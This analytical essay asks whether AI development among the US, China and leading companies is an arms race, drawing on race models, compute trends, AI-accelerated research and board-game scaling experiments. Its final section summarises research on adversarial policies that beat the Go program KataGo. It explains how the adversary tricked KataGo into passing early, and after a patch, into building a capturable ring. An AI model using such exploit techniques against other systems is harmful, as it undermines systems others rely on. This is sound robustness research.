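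The atomic bomb shows how spending can rise as a technology's prospects become clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP. Scaling laws may have a similar effect in AI, because a company and its rivals have more reason to pay for a tenfold increase in compute if they can predict what it will achieve.

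It also matters how far behind the weaker side is. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a side that is far behind gives up, but a hostile side that is only moderately behind cuts corners to catch up, and the shared risk falls if it succeeds. People seem to behave this way in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. AI company leaders have much more at stake than the players did, and more advisers. But if the result carries over, keeping a capable rival just behind could be more dangerous than either a tie or a very large lead.

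### Whether the rivals would rather stop

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does best by racing whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, instead presents states with a *trust dilemma*, in which each would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Assurance is enough to solve a trust dilemma, without the enforcement that a prisoner's dilemma needs.

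Which of the two applies may depend on how much the states fear losing control. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing side wins, or pause, with no risk. They measure the cost of catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states and a prize that goes entirely to the winner, their formulas give the following results:

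- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state does best by copying the other, so mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable.
- Above about 8.9 times, both states pause, whatever the other does.

These figures depend on capability deciding the winner fairly reliably. If the model's uncertainty parameter doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so pausing becomes worthwhile at a much lower level of fear.

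Roussel and colleagues think states are moving towards the range where a pause is rational, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes as evidence. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025. The paper's indicators show growing concern among researchers and the public. But Trump and Xi, the two leaders who could agree on a pause, rebuffed calls from within the US technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), a news report on their September summit.

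### What the companies are building

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, Epoch AI reported in October 2026. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, after the release of ChatGPT and as Nvidia's H100 chip arrived. Part of the growth comes from the shift to better chips. In one recent quarter, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, but the computing power it shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

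The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is faster than the growth of the world's stock of AI compute, which tripled in 2025. OpenAI's computing power also grew faster, by about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI lists sites built for Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among those that have held the data-centre record. We would expect the record to change hands like this if companies were watching each other closely, but also if several of them had a fast-growing number of customers.

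*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the motives with a model. Three laboratories each decide how much of their compute to put into research that makes AI more capable. They all suffer if any of them causes a catastrophe, but the one that gets ahead wins more of a commercial prize. In the model, competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they shared a limit on research set to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If only one laboratory held back, its rivals would slow down only part of the way.

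Gan attributes most of the extra speed to the contest for commercial leadership, but this result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumes that competing laboratories spend half their compute on research, and then adjusts the strength of the contest until they choose to do so. The model leaves revenue from serving customers out of the laboratories' goals, so if they do research partly to have better products to sell next year, it would wrongly count that motive as part of the contest. The result therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain such fast development, without showing that a contest does explain it.

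### What leaders say

Company leaders cite their rivals as a reason not to slow down. According to Gan, some in the industry object that a laboratory that slowed down might lose its commercial leadership. Anthropic's case for American export controls rests on a similar fear about China. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the laboratories to keep racing as fast as before, because each would still gain as much from speeding up.

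Governments speak in similar terms. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report, says that in September Trump was unwilling to put further safeguards on AI because he wanted the United States to stay ahead. Such statements are weak evidence of motive, since a company that cites China may want looser regulation, and a chief executive who tells investors about a race may be trying to raise money. But the statements influence how a rival sees the situation, and in a security dilemma that is enough to affect what the rival does.

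### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

The two governments have been talking about the risks while they compete. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit in Washington to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". Stan (2026) wrote in *‘Always under human control’* that, by China's account, Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

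On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include exchanges on how to test advanced models before their release. The two sides had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They didn't settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

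None of the reported agreements limits how much compute either country can buy or how fast it can develop AI. They resemble the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, which made a misunderstanding less likely but did not reduce the number of missiles. In the models' terms, an alert channel and shared test methods might lower enmity and make accidents less likely, but they don't change the prize or the chances of winning it.

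### The case against calling it an arms race

Sceptics can argue that the United States and China are not racing towards the same goal. The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan concentrates on spreading AI through China's industry, consumer products and public services. Leading Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can use them, including American competitors. That would be odd if China expected the first side to build superintelligence to rule the world. If China's main goal is to use AI widely, the United States may be imagining a rival in the race to superintelligence, as it did for a time with missiles.

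Most of the spending also has a simpler explanation, which is that customers pay for what the chips do. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is used outside the top laboratories. Some competitors even supply each other, which armies at war wouldn't do. Epoch AI's data list Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to SpaceXAI, which develops rival models.

Finally, the term "arms race" may misdescribe the technology. A missile's value depends mainly on how many missiles the other side has, so two countries that both double their arsenals gain little. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer. If both countries use it to develop medicines or write software, both are better off, and neither loses because the other has more. The Cairo Review criticizes the story in which one country wins and the other loses. This is partly a criticism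 of the arms race metaphor, which can encourage governments to treat shared gains as losses.

The point about China's goals is the weakest of these. National plans don't bind every company, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Export controls also limit what Chinese companies can buy, so the large American lead in compute is little evidence of what they would buy if they could. Publishing weights can make sense for a company that is behind, because it wins users and undercuts the leader's prices. Even if Beijing had no interest in superintelligence, Washington might still race because it couldn't be sure of that.

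Commercial demand explains who pays for the chips better than it explains how fast companies buy them. Customers can switch to a better model, so companies compete to serve them, and one that falls behind may lose revenue. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. They would then be paying for some of their data centres with money that customers haven't yet provided. Spending at this rate could be a sign of racing, but railway and telephone companies also borrowed to build ahead of demand.

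The objection to the term itself is largely right about data centres. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish between races to accumulate more of an existing weapon and races to develop a new technology, and buying chips for a cloud business is neither. But the objection doesn't remove the danger Armstrong and colleagues describe. Their model requires only a prize for finishing first and a risk that grows when people hurry, so it would apply equally well to a medicine or a weapon.

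### Telling a race from ordinary investment

In the 1930s the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote down a simple equation for arms races that makes the difference precise. Let x be one side's stock of weapons, or of compute, and y its rival's. Then

dx/dt = a·y − b·x + g

Here a measures how strongly a side reacts to its rival's stock, b measures how strongly the cost of its own stock holds it back, and g measures all its other reasons to build, such as paying customers. In ordinary investment, a = 0. If two identical sides have b = 1 and g = 10, each stock settles at 10 units when a = 0, 20 when a = 0.5 and 100 when a = 0.9. If a is 1 or more, both stocks grow without limit.

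Growth figures alone can't be used to tell how strongly companies respond to their rivals' compute. If demand for AI rises everywhere, every company's stock of compute grows, even if none of them pays attention to the others. A better test would use events that change a rival's compute without changing customer demand. American export controls come close. If American companies were buying chips mainly to stay ahead of China, they should have eased off when the controls held China back. They kept buying, which suggests they were responding to customers or to each other more than to China. The test is imperfect, because the companies may have expected China to find other supplies, or might have bought even more without the controls.

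How companies use their chips also helps show whether they are racing. A company is behaving like a racer if it puts a growing share of its compute into research, beyond what future sales could justify, and like an ordinary investor if it rents spare capacity to a competitor. Outsiders seldom see how companies divide their compute, and Gan had to assume the shares.

Another test of whether companies are racing is whether they support a binding limit on research. Companies caught in a wasteful contest should welcome a rule that restrains everyone equally, while a company with profitable customers and no fear of rivals should oppose it. A limit on sales would not work as a test, since sellers may welcome a cap on total supply simply because scarcity raises prices. Amodei's call for slower progress at the frontier is consistent with a company head feeling trapped in a race, though Anthropic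 also wants the United States to keep a large lead over China.

The clearest sign that states are racing is their willingness to accept economic losses to hold a rival back. The United States gives up sales of its most advanced chips so that China has fewer of them. Customer demand can explain much of what American companies build, but not why their government stops them from selling. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the United States imposed new curbs on AI chips even as relations with China warmed, and that analysts expected the curbs to strain the truce.

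## Theory of whether a compute lead lasts

Denying chips to a rival helps only while the resulting lead lasts. One theory predicts the lead will fade, because better chips and algorithms eventually reach everyone. Another predicts it will grow, because the leader can use its better AI to speed up its research.

### The meek models argument

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two developers who both start with $1,000 to train a model. The leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, a rate based on the growth of training compute from 2010 to 2022. The follower, which trains the "meek" model, never spends more than $1,000. For both developers, chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. The follower's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the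 leader's about 14-fold.

Each developer's error falls according to the scaling law L = A × C^(−α). If both start with effective compute C₀, the shared growth factor is g and the leader's spending grows by a factor of i, then the gap in error after t years is

gap = A × (g^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × ((g × i)^t × C₀)^(−α)

The first term is the follower's removable error and the second is the leader's. The gap is zero at the start and then opens, because the leader's error falls faster. But the leader can't remove more error than there is. Once most of it has gone, further spending achieves little, while the follower still has plenty of error left to remove, so the gap closes. It is widest after

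t = ln(ln(g × i) / ln g) / (α × ln i)

years. With α = 0.155, that is about 3.3 years. On the scale the researchers use, each developer starts with 0.85 of removable error. The gap peaks at 0.20 and falls to 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much as the follower.

Spending can't grow this fast for long, because after twenty years the leader would be spending about $100 trillion a year on training, roughly the world's annual economic output. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap changed little if growth in the leader's spending slowed or stopped after five years, because extra compute was already reducing the leader's error slowly.

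People who only want to use a model catch up faster than those who train one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of a given size falls ninefold a year. A user who can afford to run a model ten times larger gets the benefit of about a hundred times as much training compute, so a user on a fixed budget can eventually run the best model available. Data on commercial models fit this prediction, since cheap models drew closer to the best ones on a test of knowledge and reasoning. The evidence on training is weaker. Results that used a model's size as a rough substitute for its training budget were inconclusive, and the gap may even have been growing.

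### Measures with and without a ceiling

Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three of the original paper's authors, generalised its argument from prediction error to any measure of performance that improves smoothly with compute. If the measure has a ceiling, the proof is short. Both developers' scores keep rising towards that ceiling, so the difference between them shrinks towards zero.

Measures without a ceiling need a stricter condition. If P(C) is performance at effective compute C and grows regularly enough, the gap vanishes only if

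P(C) / log log C → 0

as C grows. The double logarithm marks the boundary for the following reason. Suppose one developer's compute grows as a^t and the other's as b^t, with b larger than a. The logarithms are t × log a and t × log b, which move further apart every year. Taking the logarithm again gives log t + log log a and log t + log log b. The difference between these is constant, so a measure that grew like log log C would keep a permanent gap. A measure must grow even more slowly than that for the follower to catch up.

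Few things that people care about grow as slowly as log log C. With natural logarithms, increasing compute from 10^26 to 10^71 operations raises it by only one. The result also holds if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, although the follower then takes longer to catch up.

A hypothetical example, using the growth rates from Fogelson and colleagues, shows how two developers can converge in their error rates on a fixed test while diverging in direct contests. Chips improve 1.36-fold a year, algorithms improve 2.8-fold, and the leader triples its spending every year. Both developers start with a 20% error rate on the test, and halving it takes 90 times as much effective compute. In direct contests, strength grows with the square root of effective compute (a decisiveness of 0.5).

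| Year | Follower's error | Leader's error | Gap in points | Ratio of strengths | Leader's chance of beating follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 2 | 13.2% | 9.4% | 3.8 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 6.5% | 4.3 | 5.2 | 84% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 4.5% | 4.3 | 9 | 90% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 4.1 | 16 | 94% |
| 6 | 5.8% | 2.1% | 3.7 | 27 | 96% |
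| 7 | 4.7% | 1.4% | 3.3 | 47 | 98% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 1.0% | 2.9 | 81 | 99% |

From the fourth year on, the follower appears to be catching up on the test, but its chances of winning a direct contest keep falling.

Chess programs show the same difference between win rate against humans, which has a ceiling, and strength relative to each other. Suppose both developers' programs start level with the world champion and improve at the rates in the table. After ten years, the follower's program beats the champion about 99.9% of the time and the leader's almost always, but the leader's program beats the follower's at odds of 243 to 1. That lead would eventually disappear if both programs approached perfect play and, as most experts expect, perfect play leads to a draw.

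A small difference in error rate can also make a large difference in the length of task a model can finish. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a model fails each step independently at the error rate in the table. In year 4, the follower has an even chance of finishing a task of about 8 steps, and the leader has an even chance of finishing one of about 15. By year 8, the follower has the same chance at about 18 steps and the leader at about 69. The difference between the models will become more noticeable to a programmer who wants to hand over a whole project, even as it becomes less noticeable to one who checks the code every few hours.

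Gundlach and colleagues accept that their argument may fail when AI systems oppose each other, because each benefits from finding situations the other handles badly. Even if two systems are equally good at ordinary text, one may regularly find the other's rare mistakes.

### Rivals whose budgets also grow

A follower with a fixed budget is an extreme case that doesn't describe a rival state or large company. Suppose a leader has nine times its rival's effective compute and both grow 11.4-fold a year, the leader's rate in the table. The rival then reaches each level about eleven months after the leader. The gap in error shrinks every year, but with a decisiveness of 0.5 the leader's odds in a direct contest stay at 3 to 1. Observed gaps between leading developers and their followers are also usually measured in months.

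The follower with a fixed budget falls further behind in time, even as its scores converge on the leader's. It reaches the leader's year 2 level in year 3.6 and the leader's year 5 level in year 9.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls only delay a rival on measures with a ceiling, as long as the rival's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. If the important measure has no ceiling, controls can preserve a lasting gap. Many dangerous uses of AI seem to depend on reaching a threshold. If a model can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, it may not matter much that another model could do it better.

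### How efficiency helps both sides

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, because reaching it costs less. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The *performance effect* is that developers can achieve more with any given budget. A discovery that lets a small laboratory match last year's best model usually also lets a large laboratory build a better one.

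At the growth rates in the table, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $1.2 million in five years. A developer who spent $1 billion then would get 800 times as much effective compute. Large investors are therefore usually the first to find a new capability, and may have a monopoly on it until others can afford it. The same is true of dangerous capabilities, so the leader may have some time to prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

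A ceiling on performance weakens the performance effect but not the access effect, so followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why the leader might still keep its position. It may have tied customers to its other products while it was ahead, and it can run more copies of an equally good model. Extra copies may not be enough against some threats, however. For example, even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed.

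### What the meek models argument leaves out

The argument doesn't cover winner-take-all contests. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading, where a tiny advantage in speed can be worth a great deal, and lawsuits, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument. Whether a tiny advantage is enough depends on how finely the contest distinguishes between competitors. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell, with a 5% risk of error, which of two models predicts language better. Their formula gives about 13 tokens (words or parts of words) when the gap is at its peak of 0.20, and about 220 after twenty years. A customer who tries each model for a few minutes might choose almost at random, while an automated market that compares them millions of times would reliably find the better one.

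The argument also assumes that algorithms spread. A leader that keeps its best methods secret improves faster than its followers. If the follower in the table got only half of the algorithmic progress (1.67-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold), the gap in error would peak at 7.6 points instead of 4.3, and after ten years it would be 5.2 points instead of 2.1. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the follower still catches up in the long run, as long as some progress keeps reaching it.

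Companies believe they have secrets worth protecting. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster.

The length of the transition may matter more than its end state, because a war or a takeover of a market could happen while the gap is widest, and the leader would then benefit almost as much as if its lead were permanent. The timing is also very uncertain. With an older estimate of α, 0.057, the gap that Gundlach and colleagues calculate would peak after about ten years instead of 3.3. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to newer models, because their scaling law describes models that learn to predict a fixed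 body of human text, while newer ones also learn by practising tasks and from text that other models write.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The meek models argument treats progress in algorithms as a background trend. But if AI does much of the research, the developer with the best AI may discover better algorithms sooner and use them to build still better AI. Its software would then improve faster than its rivals', turning its original compute advantage into a larger advantage in effective compute.

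Suppose two developers with equal resources follow the same path six months apart, and research becomes twice as fast once AI reaches a certain level. In the six months before its rival reaches that level, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in a year at the old speed. The rival then speeds up too, so it stays six months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled. The lead in time also grows if the leader has more compute for experiments or if the rival has to rediscover the leader's methods. Even a faster leader can't go past the upper limit of a bounded measure, so the feedback loop matters most on unbounded measures such as relative strength.

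The loop does not necessarily sustain itself, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. To keep it going, each gain in capability has to add more research effort than the next gain requires. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), whose paper *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses in its own analysis, quantify this condition by measuring capability in points on Epoch AI's index of general ability. They estimate that each point raises effective research effort by about 9%, but the increase would have to be about 17% for AI to speed up algorithmic progress without other help.

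If each point raised effort by 9%, and the pace of research is proportional to effort, each point would take about 7% longer than the one before, unless the developer added chips or people. After ten points, progress would be about half as fast. If each point raised effort by 20%, progress would speed up instead.

### Evidence that the loop has started

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

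The AI Futures Project treats this as a sign that research will soon accelerate much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the version of their model that forecast the fastest progress gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November 2026. Such a large miss is a reason to take the acceleration seriously, but also to be cautious about the model's next forecast. METR's report influenced the new forecast more than anything else did, so the two aren't independent evidence.

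Jaffe and Sherburn measured one part of the loop, how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. They call this skill *experimental taste*. Each model worked on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data, with 40 hours on a single advanced chip. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

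The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the experimental compute to reach the same result. This efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every fourteen months before that. If the trend applies to research at the leading laboratories, better taste alone raises the value of experimental compute by about 16% for each point on Epoch AI's index. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that a fully automated laboratory would then meet the condition for a self-sustaining loop across most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible.

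That conclusion depends heavily on full automation. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The tasks were also easier to score than most research. When the scoring method was hidden on four of them, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, but with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

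The quality of the final results grew much more slowly than efficiency, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 AI solutions that the researchers classified contained a fundamentally new idea. The human experts didn't produce one either, so the lack of new ideas may reflect the tasks as much as the models.

TasteVal doesn't test the separate skill of choosing which problems to work on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the research literature up to 2025, asked for research proposals, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched human researchers on broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. A good idea scores badly on this test if nobody happened to pursue it. Judging proposals by expert opinion is also imperfect. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced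 researchers' preferences between safety research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with its answers only 77% of the time.

### Who benefits from faster research

Even if AI speeds up research, the leader may not keep the benefit to itself. Opus 5.5 is on sale, so rivals can use it to choose their experiments too. The leader's advantage comes from how much better its best internal model is than the best model its rivals can buy or download. It gives up much of this advantage if it sells its newest model right away, but it may need the revenue to buy chips.

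A richer developer might get better research than its rivals from the same model by giving it more compute. Jaffe and Sherburn found that an older model, Opus 5.0, chose experiments more efficiently when it could spend more compute on thinking. In their most demanding setup, it was 1.38 times as efficient as at its normal maximum and cost 53% more, though the uncertainty range included no improvement.

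Theft could cancel much of this advantage. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains an AI that can replace its researchers soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model. Stealing the recipe would give China access to the leader's secret progress, making that progress shared, as the meek models argument assumes. If China also stole the model, it could start running the research loop at once, but its supply of chips would limit the speed.

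## Board-game experiments with unequal compute

Board-game experiments provide values for decisiveness, the exponent that contest theory does not specify. Researchers train many players with the same method but different amounts of compute, then have them play each other thousands of times. The player with more compute usually wins. But researchers have also trained players solely to beat one particular opponent, and some of these have beaten far stronger players while using a fraction of the compute those players used.

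### Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 Hex players with AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses this information to look ahead. The network then trains on the search results.

Jones varied the compute by changing the network's size and the length of training, and used seven board sizes, from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the players at different stages of training. Each snapshot played 1,024 games against every other snapshot on the same board size, moving first in half of them.

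The best rating for each amount of compute follows a curve of the same shape on every board. With too little compute, a player does no better than one that moves at random. Its rating then rises by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until the player is perfect and the rating levels off. Jones found no sudden jumps, and could accurately predict the curves for larger boards from those for smaller ones.

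On the straight part of the curve, Jones's rule of thumb is that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. The figure is the same in a simple lottery where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Each number is equally likely to be the highest, so a player's chance of winning is proportional to its compute. Jones suggests that a Hex player may in effect have a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, and that whoever picks the better strategy wins, but accepts that the similarity to the lottery could be a coincidence.

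### From ratings to decisiveness

A slope of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a decisiveness of 1, so dividing a slope by 400 gives the decisiveness exponent. Jones's Hex slope of 500 points gives a decisiveness of 1.25, compared with exactly 1 for the lottery. The difference is small when one player has twice as much compute as the other. The Hex slope implies that this player wins 70% of games, compared with 67% under the lottery.

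Decisiveness has been lower in other games. For *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros also used AlphaZero, training 1,326 players of Connect Four and 714 of Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. Decisiveness was about 0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute.

They don't know why the scaling is so much steeper in Hex. The cause may be a difference between the games, or that Jones made networks both deeper and wider, while they only made theirs wider. They also warn that better-tuned training could change the exponents, as it did for the first language-model scaling laws.

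Elo ratings assume the ratio formula, so their good fit to the results isn't independent evidence for it. In an earlier study, *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Neumann and Gros tested it with a rating method that estimates the formula from game results. They compared networks of different sizes in Connect Four, Pentago and Oware, a seed-capturing game. Ratings still rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of network size, though the line flattened slightly for the largest networks. A network twice the size of its opponent therefore had much the same advantage whether both were small or both were large, which fits the ratio formula but not the difference formula.

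In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) extended the method to two single-player video games. In Starpilot the player flies a spaceship, and in Craftax it explores, fights and gathers resources. The researchers gave every AI player the same levels and counted the higher scorer on each level as the winner. The comparison is a race because neither player can interfere with the other. Ratings rose by 241 points for every tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and by 224 in Craftax, close to the values for Connect Four and Pentago.

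| Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Decisiveness | Chance of winning with 2 times the compute | With 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 70% | 95% |
| Random-number lottery | 400 | 1 | 67% | 91% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 | 60% | 80% |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 60% | 78% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |

For a 90% chance of winning, a player needs about 6 times its opponent's compute in Hex and about 54 times in Connect Four. With the ninefold compute advantage that Parrack attributes to the United States over China, a player would win 94% of games in Hex and 77% in Connect Four. Nobody has shown that competition between countries follows the pattern of either game.

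Zheng and colleagues also tested how far such trends extend. They fitted each line to players trained with at most 10^17 operations and used it to predict the rating of one trained with 100 times as much compute. The predictions were about 80 points too high in both games, an error of 11 percentage points in an even match. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute raised the rating by about 100 points, less than half of what the line predicted. The researchers tried only one network size at the largest budget, so a different size might have achieved a higher rating.

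### Where the rule fails

More compute stops helping once both players are close to perfect. Jones's program took about three hours on a single consumer graphics card to learn to play 9×9 Hex almost perfectly. Its best versions matched MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of that size. In Connect Four, the largest networks came within ten Elo points of a perfect player, and making them larger barely improved their play.

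The point at which more compute stops helping rises quickly as the game gets harder. In Hex, each additional row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. If that continued, perfect play on an 11×11 board would take about 49 times as much compute as on a 9×9 board. Extra compute that gives no advantage on the smaller board could therefore still help on the larger one.

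Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that playing strength in Checkers and Oware rose with network size up to a point and then fell. They ruled out perfect play as the cause of the decline in Oware, because networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

One proposed explanation is that many different games of Checkers or Oware end in the same few positions, so those positions appear unusually often in the training data. The largest networks became better at judging these final positions and worse at judging early positions, which matter more.

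Zheng and colleagues saw a temporary reversal in Craftax. With 10^14 operations, a large network beat a smaller one. With three times as much compute, the smaller one was better, and with ten times as much, the larger one was ahead again. The researchers think the players were switching from fighting enemies to finding the entrance to a dungeon, which earned more. They were replacing one skill with another, so they didn't need a larger network, and a smaller one could practise more with the same compute.

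These measurements also compare players that learn by the same method. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a newer algorithm, KLENT, against AlphaZero in Go on a full-sized board. Both trained on the same amount of simulated play, and KLENT won every game. A prediction based on compute alone would have been an even match. Effective compute could explain the result, but only after someone had measured how much more efficient KLENT was.

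### Thinking for longer during the game

A player can also use compute during the game, by searching more positions before each move. In the ratings collected in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, has a rating of 3,055 when it plays its network's first choice without searching and 5,185 when it searches. The best human professionals, rated about 3,600 to 3,800, would beat the program without search but almost never with it.

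Jones measured how training compute trades off against this inference compute. On the 9×9 board, a player with ten times as much training compute could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position.

Whether to train longer or search longer depends on how often the player will be used. Training ten times longer takes an extra nine times the original training compute and cuts all later search compute by fourteen fifteenths. It therefore reduces total compute if later search would otherwise have used more than about 9.6 times the original training compute. A company with millions of customers should train longer, while a side with one important game to play may do better to search longer.

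A poorly trained player can't keep catching up by searching more, because the benefit of search levels off. Fogelson and colleagues cite Jones's results as a case where playing strength could in theory keep rising with inference compute but plateaued in practice.

Players with a fixed amount of compute also have to divide it between search and network size. When Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four players equal inference compute, larger networks had to examine fewer positions. Larger networks still played better up to a point, but this trend did not hold for the largest ones. When every player had more inference compute, the trend continued to larger network sizes.

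### Beating KataGo with less compute

The players in these experiments learned to play well in general. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) instead trained players to beat only one opponent, KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public.

The *adversary*, the player designed to beat KataGo, trained by playing many games against frozen copies of the program, and it learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the numbers inside it. When it searched ahead, it used the network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo, moved on to stronger ones as its results improved, and then played versions that searched more.

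The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that prevented these early passes, and this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

The researchers then repeated the attack on the corrected program. Training the new adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo by their estimate, or about 10% by a later one. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. The adversary searched only 600 positions per move.

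This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. An amateur could save the ring by first capturing the adversary's small group inside it.

The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs, but the adversary plays Go badly and loses to those amateurs.

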